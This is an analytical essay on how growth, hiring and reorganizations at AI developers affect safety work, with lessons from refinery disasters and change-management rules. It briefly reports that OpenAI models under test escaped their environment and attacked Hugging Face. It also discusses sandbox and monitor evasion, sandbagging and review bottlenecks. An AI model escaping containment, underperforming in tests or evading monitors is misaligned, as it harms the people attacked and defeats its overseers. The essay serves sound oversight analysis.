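*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company's own researchers, reports that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. It identifies human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. In response, employees have built tools that show what agents are doing, and they monitor the agents' work as a whole. The study also finds that Anthropic has been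 hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff and that hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgment.

These changes could help or hurt review. More experienced hires should be better at judging a model's work, and they need less teaching. But engineers have traditionally learned to judge code by writing it as juniors, so a company that hires fewer juniors may later run short of people who can judge code. *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (Hale, 2026) notes that employees are also spending more time in meetings. Some of those meetings may be supervision, but they also use up attention that is already scarce.

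When review is the slowest step, production pressure will be strongest there. A manager who wants faster delivery gains little by asking agents to write more, since they already write more than people can read, but asking people to approve the work faster would speed up delivery immediately. People will be tempted to accept a quicker review each time the last one caused no trouble, which would be normalization of deviance.

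Having models review code, the usual answer, would keep the number of missed faults from rising only if they missed a far smaller share of faults than people do. Models do read quickly and do not get bored. But suppose human reviewers missed one fault in ten in 2024. If there is now 45 times as much code with as many faults per line, reviewers can miss only one in 450 if the same number are to slip through. If the model wrote half as many faults per line as people did, its reviewers could miss one in 225.

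Review would also work better if the reviewing model made different mistakes from the model that wrote the code. Two versions of Claude may share blind spots because Anthropic trained them in similar ways. Checks that share blind spots protect much less than their separate success rates suggest, like the four plant defenses that fail together on rush days. A developer can reduce the overlap by using ordinary software tests, models from another company or human reviewers for some of the review.

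A developer might also reserve human review for the code that matters most. Much new code is for internal tools, experiments and tests, where a fault may do little damage. If only 2 percent of the code affects safety functions, such as the limits on what an agent can reach, the 180 hours of reading fall to under four, which an engineer could do in the time that review took in 2024. This is the best reply to the arithmetic above, but it depends on somebody sorting the code correctly. The paperwork for flight 592 described the boxes as empty, so the people who loaded them had no reason to look closely.

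### Do safety staff keep up?

A simple test would be to compare the growth of safety staff with the growth of the company, but developers do not routinely publish the numbers, and the few available figures measure different things. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most tasks, and that departures had left about 16. His estimate covered people who worked mainly on long-term risks and left out those who handled, for example, misuse by customers. That same month, Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team reported that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent so far in 2024. Both sets of figures are more than two years old, and neither covers everyone who does safety work at the company.

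Even a good count of safety staff would need careful interpretation, because a fall in their share of the workforce doesn't necessarily mean neglect. Suppose a developer grows from 300 people to 5,300 while its safety staff grows from 60 to 300. The safety share falls from 20 percent to under 6 percent. But if most of the new employees sell subscriptions and the company tests about as many models as before, five times as many people share the testing.

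The workload of each safety function grows with something different. Capability testing takes more work as a developer builds more models and those models become more capable. Security becomes harder as more employees and agents get access to sensitive systems. Overseeing agents takes more effort as they work longer hours, and monitoring for misuse takes more as customers become more numerous and use the models more heavily.

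Misuse monitoring has probably grown fastest of these at Anthropic. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes, and revenue per employee rose nearly fivefold in a year, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. Prices and products changed too, so revenue is only a rough guide to usage. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers breaking its rules. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation, in which a customer queries a model a huge number of times to train another one. That would make it mainly a commercial problem, but the staff who monitor misuse still have to find the dangerous cases among the rest.

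Growth also helps pay for safety work. Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier, and its filing lists more than $134 billion in cash and similar securities. A growing company can afford to hire more people for a critical task that depends on one person, and to buy security and testing equipment that a startup of 85 people could not have bought. It can also hire specialists whom a small developer may lack, such as people who understand biological weapons.

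Money takes time to produce competent staff, though, and the dilution formula applies to safety teams too. If a developer triples its safety team in a year, at least two thirds of the team will have been on it for less than a year. Until the new members learn the work, the experienced ones have to train them while also testing the next model.

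## What became of the safety teams that AI developers dissolved or moved?

Reorganization, like hiring, changes who does safety work. OpenAI has repeatedly dissolved, merged or moved safety teams since 2024. Press counts of the teams it has "disbanded" differ, partly because only some reporters include mergers, so the record is easier to judge team by team.

### Teams that OpenAI dissolved or merged

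Superalignment was the most ambitious of these teams. OpenAI set it up in 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In a statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to align superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The team planned to build an automated researcher of nearly human ability and have it do much of the work. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by June 2023.

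Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that OpenAI dissolved their team that month and moved the remaining members into its broader research. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply. John Schulman, another cofounder, led alignment until August, when he left for Anthropic.

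*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names seven other researchers who had left by then. Goldman's source was Kokotajlo, and his estimate of AGI safety departures covers more than one team, so Superalignment's size is unclear. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up," but he also said some who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, whose size is not public, advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company, and OpenAI moved the team's members to other departments. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and business, reports that Brundage cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI.

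OpenAI formed its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam and disbanded it in early 2026. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team had seven employees and existed to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. But *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes a company description closer to technical safety work, about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values." OpenAI called the closure a routine reorganization. It moved the staff to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist," a post he left in July 2026.

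OpenAI probably lost less technical research by closing Mission Alignment than Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* implies. The article describes the team as apparently the successor to Superalignment, but seven people whose work was at least partly to promote OpenAI's mission could hardly have taken over a four-year research program.

The largest change came in July 2026, when OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been a vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024 and whose responsibilities included model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, left. Saachi Jain,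 who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

Chen wrote that the merger would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. According to WIRED, he also wrote that demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often. OpenAI therefore presented the merger as a way to cope with a faster schedule. Critics replied that safety staff who report to a head of research have less power to delay a product.

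Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left OpenAI in July, and that the departure of Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, became public in August. Several commercial executives also left that summer. One of Axios's sources called the departures as a whole an overdue clearing of weak leadership.

Some of these moves involve no dispute about safety. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* reports that in August 2025 OpenAI moved its Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers who shape how models treat people, into the larger group that improves models after their initial training.

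### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023 to track and prepare for severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. That December, it adopted the first version of its safety framework, which established the team and a Safety Advisory Group to review the team's findings (OpenAI, 2023).

The leadership of OpenAI's preparedness team changed often, and by February 2026 none of its three heads had held the post for a year. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, ran the team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in early 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that preparedness work was "distributed across multiple teams," with all governance under the advisory group. SiliconANGLE's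 *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports that the company advertised for a new head in December 2025. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to fill the post in February 2026.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained that better technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together.

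OpenAI denies disbanding the team. After The Next Web repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson told the publication that the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. All reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

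The two accounts agree on much of the substance. Different people are responsible for different subjects, the assessment work is supposed to continue, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI has not disputed that Scandinaro now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. The accounts differ mostly on whether the people who do the work still form a team, and neither settles this. OpenAI's description is fair if the subject leads share a budget, staff and regular meetings, but the newspaper's word fits better if each works in a separate group and shares only a manager with the others.

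The Next Web also wrote that people "inside the teams shipping the product" now decided whether to raise an alarm. This is a stronger claim than the Financial Times made, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the leads report to the head of safety. But Jain's own manager, Glaese, is also responsible for research.

The timing of the reported break-up attracted attention because OpenAI had disclosed in July that models under test had escaped their environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The sequence does not show that either event caused the other. OpenAI had described preparedness work as spread across several teams more than a year earlier, so the reported break-up may have ended a central team that had been re-formed only about five months before.

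### Other developers

Microsoft, like OpenAI, has restructured such teams. In March 2023 it laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 people to about seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, but product designers lost the team that had helped them apply the company's AI principles.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products, while promising to keep investing in responsible development. Around the start of 2024, Google moved staff from its Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed new AI products, to its trust and safety division. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team was growing at the same time. The restructured teams worked mainly on issues such as fairness and harm from current products, so these cases offer little evidence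 about testing for dangerous capabilities.

Outsiders know less about how xAI and the large Chinese developers divide safety work. A company that never announced a safety team can dissolve it without outsiders noticing. OpenAI named its teams, published their goals and employed people who talk to reporters, which is partly why its list of known changes is long. A shorter list at another developer, including Anthropic, would be weak evidence of stability.

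### Following the task instead of the team

A better test is to trace each safety function through the change. The first step is to list what the team did, using documents from before the reorganization. An investigator can then ask four questions about each task:

- Does a named person or post own it now?
- Does that owner get the same information as before?
- Are there enough people, with enough experience, to do it?
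- Who can stop work if the answer is bad, and has that changed?

A test result or a halted training run is stronger evidence than a company's stated intentions or the promises in its published policy, because it shows that somebody did the task at least once. Where there is no evidence, the right entry is "unknown" rather than "lost."

| Change at OpenAI | Owner afterwards | Information and staff | Stop authority |
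|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment dissolved, 2024 | Schulman until August 2024; Glaese was head of alignment by July 2026 | Many researchers left, though some continued similar work | None known before or after |
| AGI Readiness dissolved, 2024 | None known | Brundage left; the others went to several teams | None known; it was an advisory team |
| Mission Alignment dissolved, 2026 | None known after Achiam resigned | All seven employees changed roles | None known before or after |
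| Safety merged with research, 2026 | Jain, under Glaese | Chen promised earlier involvement; staff numbers unknown | Formal decision stayed with the chief executive or a delegate |

OpenAI lost researchers and advisers when it dissolved the three teams, but none of the teams is known to have had the power to stop a release. The loss of AGI Readiness is the most worrying. Its members could continue their separate projects elsewhere, but it is not clear that anyone still had the job of telling the company that it wasn't ready. Alignment research has continued more visibly. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists an October 2026 post on how the company detects misalignment in its frontier models.

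Departures are a poor guide to whether a safety function survived, because a successor may do the job equally well. Heidecke took over safety systems from Lilian Weng, who soon left OpenAI, and the testing continued. A function can also shrink without anyone leaving or a team closing. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) stopped treating persuasion as one of the severe risks it covers, leaving it to other company policies, and gave safety drills a lower priority. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that the framework had also dropped a promise to test models fine-tuned for dangerous tasks.

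Even employees can find such changes hard to follow. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that it was never clear what the company had promised, whether it had kept its promises, "or who was working on it."

### Tracing Preparedness

Preparedness is the easiest case to trace because OpenAI's framework sets out the process step by step. Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group uses this report to judge whether the model has reached the High threshold, where it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, or the Critical threshold, where it would create a new kind of threat. A separate Safeguards Report covers protections. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can review the decision,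 and the board can reverse it.

The 2023 version created the Preparedness team, but the 2025 version assigns it no step in this process, so breaking up the team would not violate the written procedure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, does list the head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to that policy. Since Scandinaro changed jobs, it has been unclear who holds that post, if anyone.

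| Task | Who has it now | Best public evidence that it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Testing cyber abilities | A subject lead under Jain | OpenAI's published assessment of its Astra model, September 2026 |
| Testing biological and chemical abilities | A subject lead under Jain | OpenAI's statement |
| Testing for AI self-improvement | A subject lead under Jain | OpenAI's statement |
| Studying less developed risks, such as models undermining safeguards | No lead announced | The October post on detecting misalignment covers part of it |
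| Judging the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | The written framework |
| Deciding whether to stop | Chief executive or delegate | The August 2026 training pause |

The leads' subjects match the three categories of risk that OpenAI tracks most closely, but the spokesperson did not name the leads. The framework has a second list of risks that OpenAI considered less ready for formal tracking, including long tasks carried out without human direction, deliberate underperformance in tests, and attempts to undermine safeguards. OpenAI mentioned no lead for these risks in its statement.

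Risks that combine several subjects are the most likely to end up with no one responsible for them. OpenAI warned in the framework that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods might get around sandboxes and monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to track. A cyber specialist could find the first ability and a different team the second. Jain or the advisory group would then have to combine the findings, whereas nobody put together the separate decisions that led to the Zeebrugge disaster. They may well do so, but there is less public evidence for this than for any other part of the old team's work.

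It is also uncertain whether the reviewers get the same information. OpenAI has announced no change to the reports that go to the advisory group, and Chen's plan should let safety staff see new models earlier. But the group depends on people who know how to question those reports. Agarwal was chairing it in April 2025, when the company said she was in effect running all its governance work. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms, but the framework does not name them, so outsiders cannot tell from it who replaced her or when.

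There are no public staff numbers from before and after the change. Without layoffs, the total may have stayed about the same, but in July OpenAI lost Heidecke and Agarwal, and Scandinaro moved to a narrower job. Jain's experience makes up for some of this loss, but she has more to oversee than a full-time head of Preparedness would, and the quicker releases that Chen described leave less time to learn the job.

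The team never had formal stop authority, so the reorganization cannot have taken it away. Under the framework, even the advisory group can only make recommendations, and the company's leaders may decide without it. However, a former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all." If that was true, moving him could have weakened informal restraint on the company without any change to the rules.

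The best evidence that somebody could still stop work came within weeks of the disputed change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company halted some training after the July incident, the first time it had paused development over safety concerns. OpenAI also cited the cyber abilities of Astra, then unreleased, as a reason for the pause. On August 18 its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, were still on hold, although smaller runs and product work continued. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the company's first model at the Critical threshold. Somebody was therefore still assessing cyber abilities, and the results affected decisions.

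OpenAI also extended the authority to pause a run to working-level staff. Under the new rules, automated monitors must alert safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior during training or testing. The staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is stronger than any authority the 2025 framework gave working-level staff, but it covers only alarms from monitors, and a decision to release a model on thin evidence would not trigger one.

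The August pause is also a limited test of whether the subject leads can delay a product. OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and journalists, legislators and other companies were watching at the time. An ordinary launch, with a deadline and an ambiguous test result, would be a better test. System cards, OpenAI's public reports on its models, offer one way to check, because the company has committed in its framework to publishing test results in every tracked category for major releases. If the biology results became less detailed after July while the cyber results did not, that would suggest that the new arrangement had weakened work on biology but not on cyber.

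OpenAI's safety rules are changing along with its structure, which makes comparison harder. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting the framework in August, when Astra was already close to that level. On September 28 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, but OpenAI described these as initial guidelines and was still working on a framework to codify them.

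## What can go wrong when whole research divisions are merged or reorganized?

Merging two divisions can change who performs nearly every safety function at once, while dissolving one team affects only a few. Google, Meta and xAI have made changes of this size since 2023. BP did too in the years before the explosion at its Texas City refinery, and investigators examined whether anyone had assessed how those changes would affect safety.

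### The Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a processing unit when they overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid ran into a drum with a stack open to the air, shot out of the top of the stack and exploded. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a 2025 digest by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), reports that 15 people were killed and 180 injured. All the dead were in or around contractors' trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the unit.

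The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) traces part of the trouble to a series of mergers. BP had one North American refinery in 1998 and five after it merged with Amoco in early 1999 and bought ARCO in 2000. Amoco had a central group for process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. BP disbanded the group and left most of its work to individual business units. A loosely organized committee from the refineries took on some of the rest, but mostly shared good practice informally.

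BP then reorganized Texas City twice. In 2001 it combined the refinery with four chemical plants. The refinery's process safety staff joined a group that served several sites, and they no longer reported directly to the refinery's head. In 2003 and 2004 BP separated the plants again and moved process safety into another new department under a new manager. The refinery had nine plant managers between 1997 and the investigation, including five from 2001 to 2003. Weeks before the explosion, consultants told its leaders that they had never seen an organization with "such a history of leadership changes" in so short a time.

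BP's own policy required managers to keep operations safe through organizational changes. The CSB found that managers discussed the changes but assessed their effects on safety only informally. They did carry out a formal assessment before giving control room operators extra duties, but they did not act on its findings effectively. They did not formally assess the budget cuts, staff reductions and reorganizations that weakened process safety.

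The CSB concluded that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed these changes. This is plausible, since frequent turnover among managers makes it harder for a refinery to act on old warnings, and BP had repeatedly put off replacing the drum with a safer system. But the refinery had also had a decade of cuts in maintenance spending, and a review might not have restored the money. The CSB also cites a 2002 survey in which only 44 percent of chemical companies covered organizational change in their procedures. Failing to review a reorganization was therefore common, so it can't by itself explain why this refinery exploded.

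### How management of change works

Management of change began as a procedure for equipment. Before engineers swap one type of valve for another, somebody checks what could go wrong. The organizational version applies the same check to changes in posts, teams and reporting lines.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out a method for managing organizational change in its 2003 *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, which HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* still lists as core guidance for sites with major hazards. One of its examples is Hickson & Welch's chemical works in Castleford, England, where fires killed five employees in 1992 as workers cleaned unstable sludge out of a vessel. After a recent reorganization, inexperienced team leaders who reported to an overworked area manager had organized the job.

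The procedure starts with a written description of the present organization, the proposed one and the reasons for the change. The British nuclear industry's guide, *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (Safety Directors Forum, 2025), adds that managers should assume any reorganization could affect safety until someone shows otherwise. They rate each change by the harm it could do if planned or carried out badly, before counting any protective measures. They should also avoid "salami slicing," or splitting a large change into small ones that each look harmless.

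Next, the company maps every task to its old and new owner, including emergency duties, paperwork and jobs outside people's official roles. The staff have to help, because some of this work isn't written down. In Castleford, this map would have included cleaning the vessel.

The company then checks whether the people taking over each task have the skill and the time for it. Suppose a tester at an AI developer spends 30 hours a week on tests and inherits 8 hours of incident work. The total of 38 hours fits into an ordinary week, but if both jobs double in the week of a launch, the tester needs 76 hours. HSE therefore recommends looking at peak workloads as well as average ones, and testing the new organization against realistic emergencies, on paper or in exercises.

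Managers set conditions for going ahead with the change, such as completed training and a trained substitute for each critical post. Someone independent of the project should challenge the plan. In a large reorganization, nuclear companies may also set "hold points," where work stops until there is evidence that the previous stage went well.

Even a reorganization meant to reduce staff usually creates extra work during the transition, because people have to train successors and rewrite procedures. HSE advises companies to make the change in phases, arrange extra cover and have experienced people supervise anyone new to a safety task. Some nuclear companies also use "shadow working," a trial of the new arrangement before it fully replaces the old one.

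The last step is a review, often six months to a year after the change, since the effects can be slow to appear. The company compares measures such as overtime and overdue maintenance with figures it collected beforehand. If the risk has grown, it should be ready to reverse the decision.

The evidence for this procedure comes from accident investigations and professional experience, not from comparisons between companies. People can also evade it. The Safety Directors Forum admits that many assessments in the nuclear industry are still retrospective, because senior managers do not understand the process or their part in it. An assessment written after the decision can easily become a formality, as the Nimrod safety case did. Caution can also do harm, because a reorganization that drags on leaves staff anxious and overworked.

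### Where the law requires it

British nuclear sites face the strictest rule. *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), reproduces the license condition on organizational change. The license holder must control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, classify the change by its importance for safety, and document why it is safe. ONR can order a company to halt a reorganization, and the company then can't resume it without ONR's consent. The rule also covers corporate headquarters and changes to the board.

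American federal law is much narrower. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires management of change for process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. According to *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memo from OSHA's director of enforcement, a merger or budget cut needs a review only if it leads to a change in one of those five things. A plant must carry out a review if it cuts so many operators that the rest can't follow the existing procedures, but not if it changes corporate staff whose duties don't relate to operations or maintenance. On this reading, BP could probably have disbanded Amoco's central safety group without a review.

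The CSB had asked OSHA in 2007 to write organizational changes into the rule itself. OSHA replied that the rule already covered them where they mattered, and promised the memo. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) called this response unacceptable, because a memo is less permanent than a regulation and a court might refuse to enforce OSHA's interpretation. By March 2025, this was the only one of the CSB's 26 Texas City recommendations still open.

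California went further after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Since 2017, its refinery rule, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, has required a written assessment before a refinery reduces staffing or increases employees' responsibilities by 15 percent or more for more than 90 days. The refinery manager must certify that the assessment is accurate. An oil industry group sued over the rule in 2019. The settlement led to the amendments in the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, which leave the section on organizational change unchanged.

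| Where | What triggers an assessment | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear sites | Any change to structure or resources that may affect safety | ONR can halt the change |
| California's 11 oil refineries | Lower staffing or job grades, longer or shorter shifts, or a large increase in duties | The state can demand the documents |
| Most other US refineries and chemical plants | Only changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities | OSHA can cite the company for a missing procedure |

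Some local rules are broader than the state's. Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Changes* (2024) applies to hazardous plants in a county near San Francisco and explicitly covers reorganizations, including those of health and safety staff.

### Google, Meta and xAI

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain, a research team based mainly in California, with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, took charge of the new unit, Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote that combining the two teams' talent and computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI." He also said the new unit would help Google build more capable systems more safely.

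Before the merger, DeepMind had its own review committee, and Google's company-wide reviews covered Brain's work. Afterwards, a Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed Google DeepMind's projects, and a second council, led by DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks. In April 2024, Google also moved its Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building models.

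Google DeepMind published more safety testing after the merger. In March 2024 it published tests of its Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, and in May it published its first safety framework. But in March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, about three weeks before publishing the model card, which summarizes the model's tests. It is hard to attribute any of this to the merger, because other developers began similar testing in those years and some also published results late.

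Meta has reorganized more often. Its research laboratory, FAIR, dates from 2013. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, placed FAIR and the company's model and product teams in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. The stated aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone." Meta split the division into four groups in August and cut about 600 of its jobs in October, sparing the group building its most advanced models. Wang wrote that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would be more "load-bearing." This may well speed up research, but the division also loses more when one person is ill, overworked or hired by a rival.

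In 2026 the changes spread across Meta. Guardian Liberty Voice's *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams* (2026), from a small news site, reports 8,000 layoffs and 7,000 transfers to AI teams. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reports that Meta also explored cutting some teams by up to 60 percent and having AI agents do the work, but cancelled a second wave of layoffs when the agents underdelivered. Employees had also rebelled, according to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), which draws on internal documents. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, describes low morale afterwards. HSE counts low morale among the causes of human failure after a change.

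Meta had also been reducing its number of managers. Tronco (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*, reports that the company spent a year telling managers to write code and then asked some engineers whether they would like to lead teams again. The engineers were in the Applied AI division, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026). HSE says companies should assess changes such as removing a layer of managers, because somebody has to take over the checking those managers did. Meta was willing to reverse course, as the guidance recommends, but the reported reasons were unrelated to a safety assessment.

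Less is public about Meta's safety work during these changes. Meta published its safety framework, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, in February 2025, before it created the new division. In April 2026 it announced the division's first model, Muse Spark, and summarized tests for those risks and for loss of control, so someone was still testing for the main risks. Outsiders do not know how many of the people who lost their jobs had worked on such tests, or who took over their work.

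SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Elon Musk, who controlled both companies, said the main aim was to build data centers in orbit, where solar power is plentiful. He also reorganized xAI that month. He said the change would let the company work faster and had meant parting with some employees. By then about half of xAI's 12 cofounders had left.

The safety record at xAI was already thin. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish a model card until August. That month it also published a risk management framework, in which it said it intended to name an owner for each major risk. In February 2026 a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job there and that a separate department would exist only to reassure outsiders. He pointed to SpaceX's record without such a department, but SpaceX launches its rockets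 under federal licenses, so outside regulators deserve some of the credit. The former employee's account is anonymous and may be unfair. A list of the named risk owners before and after the acquisition would help settle the matter, but outsiders don't have one.

### The Google merger as a worked example

Google's merger is the best of the three cases to work through because both laboratories published a lot and several years have passed. Google may have done its own assessment in 2023 without publishing it. The table shows how much of the mapping step an outsider can complete.

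| Safety function | Before April 2023 | After the merger | What outsiders cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release review | A committee at DeepMind; company-wide reviews for Brain | Responsibility and Safety Council | Who decided during the changeover, and who could overrule the council |
| Capability testing | Little public evidence of tests for severe risks | Tests of Gemini 1.0, published in March 2024 | When the work got an owner, a budget and enough staff |
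| Alignment research | A team at DeepMind and individual researchers at Brain | A larger team at Google DeepMind | How many of Brain's researchers joined, changed subject or left |
| Security and misuse monitoring | Mostly Google's company-wide teams | No major change announced | Whether those teams knew what the new unit was training |
| Incident response | Unknown | Unknown | Whom a worried researcher was supposed to call |

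The gaps in the table are mostly from the changeover, when two sets of reviewers were becoming one. Nothing in the table suggests that Google lost a safety function. At Texas City, too, BP's policies on paper assigned process safety to someone throughout.

The merger could have increased or reduced the testing each model received. Brain and DeepMind had each been training large language models. Suppose each had six testers and released one model a year. If the merged unit also released one model a year, all twelve testers could work on it, including specialists who had previously been available to only one laboratory. If the merger sped up development, as Pichai intended, and the unit released four models a year, each model would get the equivalent of three testers, half as many as before.

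Before going ahead, Google could sensibly have required a named owner and a substitute for every row of the table. During the transition, both groups of reviewers could have examined the first joint model separately and compared their findings. Google launched that model, Gemini, in December 2023, less than eight months after announcing the merger. A review six to twelve months after the merger could therefore have covered the launch, including whether the reviewers had enough time and whether anyone's objection was lost.

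A single release process prevents staff from choosing the more lenient of two committees, and it helps lessons from one model reach the people who review the next. But a blind spot in that process affects every model, and there is no longer a second laboratory whose different methods might reveal it.

The assessors would also have had to consider later changes. Google moved its Responsible Innovation staff around the start of 2024, its Responsible AI teams that April and the team behind the Gemini app in October. Each move had a reasonable purpose, and nothing suggests that Google made them separately to avoid scrutiny. But an assessor who considered each move on its own might approve them all without noticing that most of the people who had reviewed Google's AI in early 2023 now had a new manager, a new division or both.

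The full nuclear procedure would be a heavy burden for companies that reorganize several times a year. The mapping step is much less work: it might take a small group a week or two for a division of a few hundred people, and it would catch the simplest failure, a task that nobody is responsible for.

### Do AI rules require an assessment?

No frontier AI developer appears to have publicly committed to assessing the safety effects of a reorganization before making it. Developers' safety frameworks mostly describe what happens when a model becomes more capable, and contain little about changes in the jobs of the people who test it.

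The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to a legal requirement. It asks them to assign clear responsibility for severe risks and to give the responsible people enough staff, money and computing power. They must also reassess their safety framework if they have reason to think that their ability to follow it has been, or will be, seriously undermined. A badly planned merger could trigger this reassessment, but only if the developer noticed the danger, whereas a British nuclear company has to look for it. Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

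California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to describe the internal governance that puts it into practice. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why they changed it. A developer that reorganizes the people who carry out the framework without changing its text does not have to publish a new version.

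## Should safety staff be independent or sit inside the teams that build models?

When OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations in July 2026, critics objected that safety staff would lose their independence. Independent safety staff report through managers who are not responsible for delivery, while embedded staff work inside a research or product team and report to its head. Past disasters offer evidence for both sides. Supporters of independence can cite the 737 MAX crashes, before which Boeing employees checked their own employer's work, while supporters of embedding can cite Nimrod, where the independent adviser approved the safety case without reading the reports.

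The argument runs together four questions that a company can answer separately:

- Where do the safety staff work from day to day?
- Whom do they report to?
- Who sets their pay and budget?
- Who has stop authority?

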